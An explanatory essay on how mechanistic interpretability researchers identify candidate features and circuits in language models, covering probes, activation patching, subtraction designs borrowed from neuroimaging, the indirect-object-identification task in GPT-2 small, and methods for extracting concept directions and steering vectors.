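# How interpretability researchers identify features and circuits before explaining them

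## What has to be identified before it can be explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers learned in training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people design the training procedure but do not choose what a model learns from it. An engineer can print every number in a language model and still not know which of them, if any, have to do with truth or refusal. Researchers therefore have to find the relevant parts of the model before they can explain them.

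A network's most obvious parts, the small units called neurons, are of little help because one neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that a functionally relevant component can be any structure that serves a function, including a pattern spread over many neurons, which leaves many candidates to examine. They say researchers should look for such components much as biologists look for them in organisms.

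### One sentence in a transformer

Take the sentence "Paris is in France." and a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each word here is one token and the full stop another, which makes five. The model replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the full stop can come to carry something about both "Paris" and "France". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

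h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the vectors midway through the layer, when attention has made its addition and the MLP has not. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the set of numbers that the network computes at one place while it processes one input, such as the residual stream at the full stop after layer 12. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

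An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which researchers think some property varies. To find where an activation falls on the line, researchers multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add up the products. If the total is usually high for true sentences, such as "Paris is in France", and low for false ones, such as "Paris is in Spain", the direction separates true from false. Not everything in a network can be described by a line. Barez and colleagues review a number of counterexamples and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

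A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, often as a direction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for a thing inside the model and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Much confusion goes away if "feature" means the content, and if a direction that a method returns is only a *candidate* until someone tests it. A *concept* is the human category that the researcher hopes a feature will match. There may be no match, since a network can group its inputs in ways that people have no word for.

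Directions describe what a network represents at one place. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The standard small example is a circuit that continues repeated text. If B was followed by C earlier in the text and B has just appeared again, the model predicts C. In a two-layer transformer, this takes two attention heads, which are components that move information between token positions. The first head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries information about B. The second head, working at the later B, uses that information to find C.

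Researchers often use four tools. A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures the effect on the output. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. If the model starts to treat "Paris is in Spain." as true after receiving an activation from "Paris is in France.", that activation carried something the output depends on. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or *latent*, is a candidate feature, but Barez and colleagues warn that many latents may play no causal role.

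### Why finding comes before explaining

Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a model deceives. She collects honest and deceptive replies, but the deceptive ones are longer. She finds a direction that separates their activations and names it the deception feature, though it tracks length. She then spends three months tracing which components write to it. Even if her tracing is faultless, it explains how the model tracks length, not how it deceives. Length is a plausible alternative, since it was among the properties that early probing studies tried to read from activations.

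Or suppose the lengths match, but she reruns the method with a different random seed and gets a direction almost at right angles to the first. It is then unclear what she spent three months studying.

A researcher can also misapply the concept of deception. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and Williams and colleagues list jokes, fiction, role play and plain error as ways to say something false without deception. A direction may therefore reliably separate false replies from true ones without having anything to do with intention.

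The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained. Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, argues that much experimental work in psychology goes into finding out what the object of study is, whereas philosophers of science have tended to write as if researchers already knew. She calls such objects "epistemically blurry". Her example is working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds. Psychologists long put its capacity at seven items, give or take two. Then Nelson Cowan argued for four, give or take one, and the debate that followed was largely about how to count. People group items into chunks, so three digits may take up the room of one, and nobody can state the capacity without a way of telling a chunk from its parts. As Feest says, this dispute is about how to describe the explanandum, not how to explain it.

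Truth, refusal and deception in language models seem at least as poorly defined as working memory. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be one of several representations of refusal, with others spread over different layers and still undiscovered. Identifying something to explain, such as "the representation of refusal", therefore already involves a hypothesis that can be wrong.

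### Data, surface regularities and hidden phenomena

Two distinctions from the philosophy of science help clarify what kind of claim an identification is. The first, from *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988), is between data and phenomena. Its simplest example is the melting point of lead. Experimenters take a series of thermometer readings, which scatter even with good equipment because each depends on the purity of the sample, the gap between the metal and the sensor, and when the observer notices a change of colour, among other things. These readings are the data, and experimenters use their mean to estimate the melting point, which is the phenomenon. No single reading has to match it exactly. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why one particular reading came out at 327.9.

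Data are specific to the apparatus that produced them, but a phenomenon should be detectable by quite different procedures. Physicists at CERN found evidence of weak neutral currents, an effect of one of the fundamental forces, in roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. A second laboratory found evidence of them in 8 of about 330 records made by electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward also say that one should suspect an artefact when only one very specialised body of data reveals an effect, or when the effect's character changes with the method of detection. Woodward (1989) adds that the question of whether an effect is real or an artefact becomes pressing for claims about phenomena rather than claims about data. Our researcher's activations were real data, but she was mistaken about what they were evidence of.

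*Making contact with observations* objects to the distinction between data and phenomena as drawn, arguing that a theory does entail and predict data once one adds suitable auxiliary hypotheses. One of its cases is the melting point of lead. Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated the distinction and defended it against several criticisms. The objection is, if anything, stronger for neural networks than for lead, because a computer with the model's parameters and the input can recompute the activations at will. But deriving a probe's score would also require specifying which sentences the researcher chose, which layer she used and how she trained the probe. Those are facts about her study, and she did not set out to explain the score, even if a theory could explain it.

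An earlier paper, Feest (2011), *What exactly is stabilized when phenomena are stabilized?*, draws a finer distinction than the one between a single reading and a melting point. A *surface regularity* is a pattern in the data that recurs when researchers repeat the work. A *hidden phenomenon* is the underlying regularity that scientists take to be responsible for that pattern. Individual data can indicate the hidden phenomenon only because they are instances of the surface regularity.

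These distinctions give three claims about truth in a language model, each stronger than the last. The first is that a probe labels 95 of 100 sentences correctly. That score is data, and it reflects every peculiarity of those sentences, that layer and that training run. The second is that the probe's direction also separates true from false sentences on new subjects and in new wording, which is a surface regularity. The third, that the model represents truth, is a claim about a hidden phenomenon and goes beyond both of those results.

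Research on truth probes, as Williams and colleagues recount it, developed roughly as follows. Azaria and Mitchell decoded the truth of input sentences from activations and described this as extracting the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that their probes often relied on properties that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not necessarily in others, so even the basic regularity, that the probes tracked truth, was in doubt. Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to address this. They also changed activations along the direction they had identified with truth, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is much better evidence of belief, because a state that does not affect behaviour would be a poor candidate for one. It may still not be enough, since Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for belief,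 which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

*Stabilization* is the process by which scientists pick out a phenomenon and come to agree that it is more than an artefact of one experiment or instrument. Reproducing the same result every time is only part of this process. Feest imagines that the objects the astronomer Caroline Herschel was so good at picking out had turned out to be artefacts of her telescope. Her skill and the regularity of her results would still have been real, even though she had found no planets.

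To show that a pattern is robust, researchers have to vary the conditions, but each variation raises the question of whether it is still the same pattern. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle this. Suppose a truth direction fails on sentences containing "not". It may represent truth but not work for negated sentences, or it may have only tracked how plausible the words sound together. Deciding between these requires some idea of the hidden phenomenon, which researchers can study only through patterns like this one. Feest denies that this circularity is vicious. In her example from psychology, patients with known memory impairments might do well on some chunking tasks and badly on others, which would lead researchers to suspect that what they had classed as one effect was really several. On her account, researchers use observed patterns and ideas about the hidden phenomenon to correct each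 other, and the fit between the two becomes stable. Identification therefore comes before explanation in the sense that an explanation depends on it, but in practice researchers go back and forth between them.

### Three questions to put to a candidate

Researchers do most of the work of identifying a feature or circuit by testing whether the candidate recurs when they repeat the measurement, whether it is one thing or several, and whether the model uses it. Each of these questions needs a separate answer.

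Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that covers recurrence under stability, meaning agreement across random seeds, method settings and paraphrases. It covers use under causal validity, which has three parts: necessity (how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the component), sufficiency (how much remains when they replace everything else with reference values) and specificity (how far the effect is confined to the target behaviour). The framework has no separate heading for whether the candidate is one thing. Specificity is the closest criterion, but a toy model shows why it is not the same.

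A hypothetical model classifies sentences about places as true or false. Its activation at the full stop has four entries, and the model adds three of them to get a score. It answers "true" if the score is above zero, answers "false" if it is below, and guesses if the score is exactly zero.

| Entry | What it holds | Part of the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth A | +1 for a true sentence, −1 for a false one | Yes |
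| Truth B | A second copy of Truth A | Yes |
| Fame | +1 for a famous place, −1 for an obscure one | Yes |
| Length | +1 for a long sentence, −1 for a short one | No |

This model is always right. A true sentence scores 3 if the place is famous and 1 if it is obscure, and a false sentence scores −1 or −3.

A researcher who compares long sentences with short ones will find the length entry every time. The entry recurs and holds one property, but setting it to zero on any sentence doesn't change the answer, because the score does not include it.

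Another researcher compares true sentences about famous places with false sentences about obscure ones, matched for length. He subtracts the average activation of the false group from that of the true group and gets (2, 2, 2, 0). New batches built the same way always give the same direction. If he removes the part of each activation that lies along it, the score falls to exactly zero for every sentence and the model performs at chance. The candidate is therefore reproducible and the model uses it, but it combines truth and fame. His subtraction assumed that changing a sentence's truth leaves everything else unchanged, which is called pure insertion. The assumption failed because his true and false sentences also differed in how famous the places were. A specificity test would not help him, because truth and fame both affect the same behaviour.

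A method that searches for the single entry that best separates true from false would find a tie between Truth A and Truth B. Which one it returns depends on the random seed, so two runs can return different entries. Each represents only truth, and the model uses both. If either is set to zero, the score of a true sentence about an obscure town drops from 1 to 0, and the model has to guess. A researcher who ran the method once would therefore report half of what the model has as if it were the whole.

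She might also reject it by mistake. If she tries the ablation only on true sentences about famous places, the score goes from 3 to 2 and the answer stays the same. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that in real models, a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve a behaviour after an ablation, so an unchanged output does not show that the model did not use what the researcher removed.

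## What subtraction assumes, and how to build a comparison

The researcher who mixed up truth and fame subtracted one condition from another and assumed that only one thing differed between them. People have used this method since the 1860s, when the Dutch physician Franciscus Donders used it to time mental operations. Many scientists of his day assumed that such operations took no time, according to Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders*. In Donders's simplest task, a person reacts as soon as a signal appears. In a harder one, she has to choose between responses depending on which signal it is. Suppose the simple reaction takes 200 milliseconds and the choice reaction takes 280. Both involve noticing a signal and making a movement, so by the method Donders published in *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the extra 80 milliseconds are the time she needs to choose.

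Brain imaging researchers adopted the same subtraction. They scan a person at rest, scan her again while she recognises faces, and subtract the first scan from the second. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* describes this as the usual format of imaging experiments. If the blood-oxygen signal in some region is higher in the second scan, researchers infer that the region has something to do with faces. An interpretability researcher who subtracts average activations on false sentences from those on true ones makes the same kind of inference about truth.

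### Pure insertion and the objections to it

Donders's subtraction gives the right answer only if adding a choice leaves the noticing and the moving unchanged. This assumption is called pure insertion, and *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes it as the primary assumption of cognitive subtraction, the method of the original brain-imaging studies. It can easily fail. In the simple task, a person knows in advance which finger she will move and can hold it ready. In the choice task she can't, so the movement itself may start more slowly, and the 80 milliseconds would include some of that delay.

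Donders himself had doubts. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes his comparison with someone who enters a room first from one side and then from another to do something there. He wrote that this person is unlikely to leave through a third door after the same interval both times.

In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) made the doubt testable. They define pure insertion as the assumption that the components of a task do not interact. An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only when two factors are present together. Their example is naming an object, which requires a person to recognise the object and retrieve the sound of its name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, a brain region that responds when people recognise objects, but it strongly changed how much the region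 responded to objects. An experimenter who studied name retrieval without objects would have concluded that the region played no part in it.

Subtraction can also measure the size of a change correctly but mislead researchers about its source. Kubit and Jack (2013), in *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, discuss a region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes that becomes more active when people expect a target in one place, see it in another and have to redirect their attention. Researchers usually infer that the region helps to redirect attention. Kubit and Jack suggest that part of the rise comes from the angular gyrus, which belongs to a network involved in thinking about other people. Focused attention suppresses this network below its resting level, and activity returns towards that level when the focus breaks. On their account, this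 part of the rise reflects the end of suppression rather than an added operation. They attribute the rest to a neighbouring area, the supramarginal gyrus, which becomes active when people detect a target.

Kubit and Jack's evidence is indirect. In a meta-analysis of published scans, the peak for redirecting attention lay between the peaks for detecting targets and for reasoning about other people's thoughts, as it would if the scans had blended two neighbouring signals. Kubit and Jack call the hypothesis tentative because they did not manipulate the two effects separately, and they acknowledge that finer imaging may reveal a region specific to redirecting attention. Even so, a rise in activity has at least two possible causes, and subtraction gives the same result for both.

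### A two-by-two example

Suppose that a unit, in a brain or a network, gives these readings in four conditions.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1 | 2 |
| With A | 3 | 7 |

A researcher who tests A without B gets 3 − 1 = 2. Another who tests A with B gets 7 − 2 = 5. Neither has made a mistake. If the two factors simply added, A would contribute 2 and B would contribute 1 to the baseline of 1, and the unit would read 4 with both. It reads 7. The surplus is the interaction:

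7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3.

A single subtraction uses only two of the four cells, so repeating it will never reveal the interaction. A *factorial design* includes every combination of the factors, so it fills all four cells. Friston and colleagues propose using the *main effect* to describe what A does independently of B, and the interaction to describe how the two combine. The main effect is the average effect of A over the conditions of B. Here it is 3.5, but A does not have that effect in any condition. The average also depends on how often B occurs. If B is present in three quarters of the data, the average effect of A is 4.25.

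In a *conjunction* design, researchers compare several pairs of conditions. The two conditions in each pair differ in A, the pairs differ from one another in other ways, and the researchers keep only what A changes in every pair. The unit in the table passes because A raises its reading both with and without B. A second unit might read 1 with neither factor, 1 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 5 with both. Its interaction is also 3, but it fails because A has no effect on it without B. A researcher who had tested A only in the presence of B would have accepted both units. *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) shows that a factorial design allows both analyses, with the conjunction identifying what the tasks have in common and the interaction identifying effects specific to one of them. The two are best used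 together, since the first unit passes the conjunction test even though B more than doubles the effect of A.

Psychologists who measure reaction times also use factorial designs, but they look for factors that do *not* interact. Saul Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) proposed this as a way around the limits of Donders's method. The experimenter makes a task's existing operations easier or harder instead of adding a new one. *Timing the Brain* describes an experiment by Stanislas Dehaene in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. He varied whether the number was a digit or a word, how close it was to five, and which hand gave the answer. The effects on reaction time were additive, as one would expect if reading the number, comparing it with five and selecting a response were separate stages. In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013),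 Sternberg discusses a similar result and cautiously describes additive effects as *consistent* with separate stages.

Whether two factors interact can also depend on the scale. If the unit in the table had read 6 with both factors present, the interaction would have been 2. But A would have tripled the reading both without B (from 1 to 3) and with B (from 2 to 6), so there would have been no interaction on a logarithmic scale. This matters for language models because researchers can measure an output in probabilities or in their logarithms.

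### What carries over to neural networks

Networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. If a researcher gives a model the same input twice, its activations are the same apart from tiny rounding differences, so she doesn't need to average over repeated trials. She still has to average over prompts, since any one prompt may be unusual. Locations in a transformer are also fixed. Layer 12 at the fifth token is the same place in every run, and two prompts line up position by position as long as they have the same number of tokens. In the cortex, Alexander and colleagues argue, waves of activity travel along paths that change from trial to trial, and averaging the trials removes most of them.

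Researchers can also change any part of a network and leave the rest alone. For any pair of components, they can remove neither, either one, or both, which fills all four cells of the table. Someone scanning a brain can vary the task but has very little control over individual parts.

The components still interact, however, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, completes a sentence with the right one of two names. The model still did well when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all the later MLPs together. Testing the later MLPs one at a time and adding up the effects would therefore have suggested that they hardly mattered. Similarly, when they removed the three attention heads that do most to copy the right name to the output,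 performance fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over.

The release of suppression also has a counterpart in neural networks. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the score of the correct name, so a change to the input could raise that score just by weakening one of them. Better experimental control lets researchers check whether pure insertion holds in the network, which is often impossible with a brain, but it does not make the assumption true.

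### Stating the behaviour and checking that the model does it

To build a comparison, a researcher states the behaviour, checks that the model does it, chooses a measure, writes pairs of prompts, and lists what each pair holds fixed. The *indirect object identification* task, designed by Wang and colleagues, is a good example because so many others have used it. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

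A statement of the behaviour should mention only inputs and outputs. For example, when a sentence introduces two names and repeats one as the subject of the next clause, the model scores the other name above the repeated one. "The model understands who receives the drink" goes further, because it includes a hypothesis about how the model reaches the answer. The statement should also make clear which inputs it covers. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Every name was a single token, which kept the token positions aligned.

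The next step is to measure how often the model does what the statement says. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent and describes about 80 percent as normal. The most likely reason for the gap is that the audit used a stricter criterion, since the right name can score above the other name and still lose to a third word, such as "the". A researcher explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" is therefore studying a nearly perfect behaviour, but the behaviour may fail one time in five if the question is why the model says "Mary" at all.

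If the model fails on many prompts, the researcher has to decide whether to keep them. In the arithmetic experiments of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) discarded the prompts that the model got wrong. This gives a cleaner comparison, but their findings then apply only to sums that the model can do.

### Choosing a measure

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or *logit*. It then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

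logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)].

This is the *logit difference*. It is zero when the two names are equally likely and positive when Mary is more likely. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the task, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The average probability of the correct name is only 49 percent, so a good deal of the probability must go to other words, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

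The logit difference doesn't change when both names' logits rise equally, which is often an advantage. Zhang and Nanda imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount. It makes "Mary" more probable but plays no part in choosing Mary over John. The disadvantage is that the logit difference can rise because Mary's logit went up or because John's went down, so researchers who care which it was have to look at the two logits separately.

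Probabilities can also make additive effects look like interactions. Suppose a model has only two names to choose from and begins with a logit difference of zero, so each name has a probability of 50 percent. Two components each add 2 to the difference in favor of Mary. The first raises Mary's probability to 88 percent, and the second raises it to 98 percent. Both contribute equally to the logit difference, but whichever is added second seems to contribute only about a quarter as much to the probability as the first.

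Probability also has a floor of zero, and Zhang and Nanda show how that led them to miss a component. They ran the model on altered prompts and restored one head at a time to its activation on the original prompt, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. On the altered prompts, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a head that worked against that answer could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, and it had to fall by 0.027 for the head to be detected. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that worked against the answer, but restoring one of them lowered the probability by only 0.022, so Zhang and Nanda did not detect it. They detected both when they measured the logit difference instead.

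### Writing the pairs

Each pair consists of the original prompt and a *counterfactual* prompt, which differs from it in the property under study. Subtraction should cancel what the two prompts share and leave what differs. There are at least three ways to change only the second "John" in the original sentence.

| Change to the second "John" | What stays the same | What is left in the difference |
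|---|---|---|
| Exchange it for "Mary" | The wording, the length, and the fact that one name appears twice | Which name appears twice, where that name first stood, and which answer is right |
| Substitute a third name, such as "Anna" | The wording, the length, and the fact that the subject is a name | Whether any name appears twice, who the subject is, and whether there is a single right answer |
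| Add random noise to its embedding | The other words | Everything the model gets from that name, plus the effects of an input unlike any in training |

An exchange is the tidiest of the three because the new sentence is as ordinary as the old one and has an equally clear answer, "John". But both sentences contain a repeated name, so a component that responds to any repetition will behave the same way in both and cancel out in the subtraction. A researcher studying how the model detects repetition could therefore miss the components she was looking for.

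If a third name replaces the repeated one, only the original prompt repeats a name, so subtraction doesn't cancel the effect of repetition. "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" has no repeated name, and either Mary or John could be the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced all three mentions with unrelated names, which also removes Mary and John. They averaged activations over these sentences, and removed a component by replacing its activations with the average. Averages over the ordinary prompts would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because every ordinary prompt repeats one. They also averaged separately for each template, so that the grammar at each position stayed constant.

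To add noise, researchers alter the *embedding*, the vector that the model substitutes for a token before the first layer. Zhang and Nanda added random noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This method needs no suitable replacement word, but the noised sentence has no wrong answer of its own, so they had to take one from the exchange to compute a logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts how the model normally works. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy a name to the output place an average of 0.58 of their attention on Mary. After an exchange, the pattern is the same with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, the heads place 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. Zhang and Nanda then restored the original activations of four earlier heads, whose output steers the copying heads away from the repeated name. On a scale where 0 is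 the altered run and 1 is full recovery, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after an exchange but only to 0.49 after noise. They describe the evidence as tentative, but it fits their suspicion that noise changes more than the information about one name.

Even the exchange changes both the repeated name, from John to Mary, and that name's position in the first clause, from second to first. The four steering heads might be passing on *which* name appears twice or *where* it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a factorial design. They took the output of these heads from altered prompts, inserted it into a run on the original prompt, and measured the logit difference.

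| Repeated name in the altered prompt | It first stood second, as in the original | It first stood first |
|---|---|---|
| John, as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The exchange moves from the top left cell to the bottom right, and the logit difference falls by 6.71. The other two cells are needed to separate the effect of the name from the effect of its place. Changing the place lowers the logit difference by 4.54 with the original name and by 4.93 with the changed name. Changing only the name lowers it by 1.78. Place therefore matters more, and the interaction is small, at about 0.4, so pure insertion is a fair approximation here. Wang and colleagues could establish this only because they had all the combinations. Their full design also included a condition with random names, and a formula that added the two effects fitted all six results with an average error of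 7 percent of the original logit difference.

### How much the choice changes the result

Zhang and Nanda compared exchanges with noise on 500 of these prompts. With probability as the measure, they detected one of the three copying heads, three of the four steering heads, and one of the two heads that work against the right answer when they exchanged the second name. When they added noise to that name instead, they detected none of the copying heads and two of the steering heads, but both of the heads that work against the right answer. All the heads they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, so each method revealed real components but missed some that the other revealed.

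Changing a different word had a larger effect. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed at least two of the three copying heads, whichever measure and method they used. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, they found all three using the logit difference, along with both heads that work against the answer, but none of the steering heads. They attribute this to each change tracing different information through the model. Either change alone would have given a clean result that left out a large part of the circuit.

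The two methods also give different results on other tasks. For facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Zhang and Nanda measured the effects of groups of neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from exchanging landmarks. By contrast, on addition and subtraction problems with another model, GPT-J, the exchange gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On a task where the model must give a year later than a stated one, the two methods picked out mostly different heads.

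Some results did hold up across methods and measures. On a task of completing the documentation for a piece of Python code, the same two heads appeared under every combination, and earlier researchers had independently identified those heads as moving the answer into place. Agreement across different counterfactuals is good evidence because one counterfactual is unlikely to introduce the same errors as another.

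Zhang and Nanda recommend exchanging words where a suitable replacement exists, measuring the logit difference, and altering several words in turn. They tested models of up to six billion parameters, so how strongly these choices affect much larger models is an open question. The reasons for the recommendations do not depend on model size, however. Exchanging words gives the model an ordinary input, and whatever the two prompts share cancels out, so it is worth listing what each pair holds fixed before running anything.

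### Properties that never vary separately

In every ordinary prompt, Mary is not the giver, and hers is also the only name that appears once. The model could get the right answer by using either property. Testing it on 100,000 such prompts does not show which one it uses, because the two properties coincide in all of them.

Wang and colleagues separated being the natural recipient from being the name that appears only once by adding a sentence in which Mary had a good day. Mary was still the natural recipient of the drink, but now both names appeared twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the logit difference was 3.64, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the drop. Much of the model's apparent ability to identify the indirect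 object had depended on which name was repeated.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the general point using *identifiability*, which is how far the available evidence can narrow down the possible answers. Hypotheses that no available observation or experiment can tell apart form an *equivalence class*, and researchers can learn at most which class contains the true hypothesis. In their example, every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. Subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other gives a difference that may reflect sentiment, topic or both, and adding more reviews of the same kind would not resolve which. To separate the two properties, a researcher needs cases in which one changes and the other does not, such as negative reviews of films.

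## Extracting a candidate direction for a concept

Once a researcher has pairs of prompts that differ in the property under study, she runs the model on every prompt and records the activation at one layer and one position. The i-th pair gives her two vectors, h_i⁺ from the prompt that has the property and h_i⁻ from the prompt that lacks it. Researchers mostly use one of three procedures to turn these vectors into a single direction, and different procedures can yield very different directions from the same vectors.

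### Three procedures

The simplest is the *difference in means*, in which the researcher subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one:

v = (1/n) Σ h_i⁺ − (1/n) Σ h_i⁻ = (1/n) Σ d_i, where d_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻.

To score a new activation h, she computes the dot product h · v, which should be higher when the property is present.

*Contrastive activation addition*, a method from Rimsky and colleagues, uses the same vector, v, to change what a model does. Each prompt is a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researcher appends the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour, records the activation at that letter, and repeats this with the other letter. She randomises which letter goes with the behaviour so that v does not simply encode the difference between "A" and "B". When the model answers new questions, she adds λv to the residual stream at the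 same layer, where λ sets the strength. A vector used this way is a *steering vector*.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the difference in means is the best single vector v for shifting the negative activations h⁻ onto the positive activations h⁺, in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between h⁺ and h⁻ + v. The proof doesn't show that v isolates the concept. If the positive prompts also contain more bullet points than the negative ones, v will include that difference too.

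The second procedure takes the *first principal component* of the pair differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. The researcher computes every d_i, subtracts their average d̄, and finds the vector u of length one that maximises

Σ (u · (d_i − d̄))².

Because u and −u give the same total, the researcher has to use the labels to decide which of the two points toward "true".

The third is a linear probe. It converts each activation into a probability,

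p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

and training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The candidate direction is w.

A probe gives weight to any entries of the activation that help tell the groups apart, which may include entries that do not change with the concept. Suppose the first entry is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, plus a disturbance that varies from sentence to sentence, and the second entry is just that same disturbance. The difference in means is (2, 0). The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the disturbance, so its direction is (1, −1). This direction detects truth very well, but steering with it also changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with truth.

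### What centring removes

*Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and found the words closest to each average. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", because activations in a layer share a large common part. Subtracting the average activation on general text produced a fantasy list that included "Elven" and "magical", and a science fiction list that included "cosmic" and "interstellar". The difference between two groups' means needs no such correction, because the common part is in both means and cancels.

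Centring the *differences*, however, subtracts their average, which is v, the vector the researcher wanted. The more consistent the effect of truth is across pairs, the more of it centring removes. Suppose truth adds exactly (2, 0) in every pair. Then every centred difference is (0, 0), and with no variation left, the first principal component is undefined, as Im and Li point out. Now suppose punctuation varies slightly, so that half the differences are (2, 0.1) and half are (2, −0.1). After centring they are (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and the first principal component is the punctuation axis, at right angles to truth.

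Researchers can fix this by leaving out the centring, or by first reversing a random half of the pairs so that the average is close to zero and centring removes little. Either way, other differences between the two prompts of a pair can still obscure the shift the researcher wants.

Im and Li compared the procedures on seven behaviours in a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions, the difference in means steered best for all seven. For refusal, the model chose the desired answer 90 percent of the time with the difference in means, 80 percent with a probe's direction and 64 percent with the principal component. In open-ended answers, though, the probe's direction did better on three of the seven. On refusal questions for which the model already favoured the desired answer, steering towards that answer with the difference in means lowered its probability by an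 average of 34 percentage points.

### A confounded mean

A nuisance such as formatting is often only partly tied to the concept. Suppose the concept adds 2 along one axis and formatting adds 3 along another, and that 90 percent of the positive prompts have the formatting but only 30 percent of the negative ones do. The average positive activation is (2, 2.7) and the average negative activation is (0, 0.9), so

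v = (2, 2.7) − (0, 0.9) = (2, 1.8).

The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine of v with the concept axis is

2 / √(2² + 1.8²) = 0.74,

which puts v about 42 degrees away from the concept.

If the researcher rebalances the prompts so that half of each group has the formatting, the averages become (2, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and their difference, (2, 0), lies exactly along the concept axis. But balancing does not correct the principal component. The table gives each direction's cosine with the concept axis. In the first two rows, whether one prompt in a pair has the formatting is independent of whether the other does.

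| Prompts | Difference in means | First component, centred | First component, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting in 90% of positives, 30% of negatives | 0.74 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Formatting in half of each group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formatting identical within each pair | 1 | Undefined | 1 |

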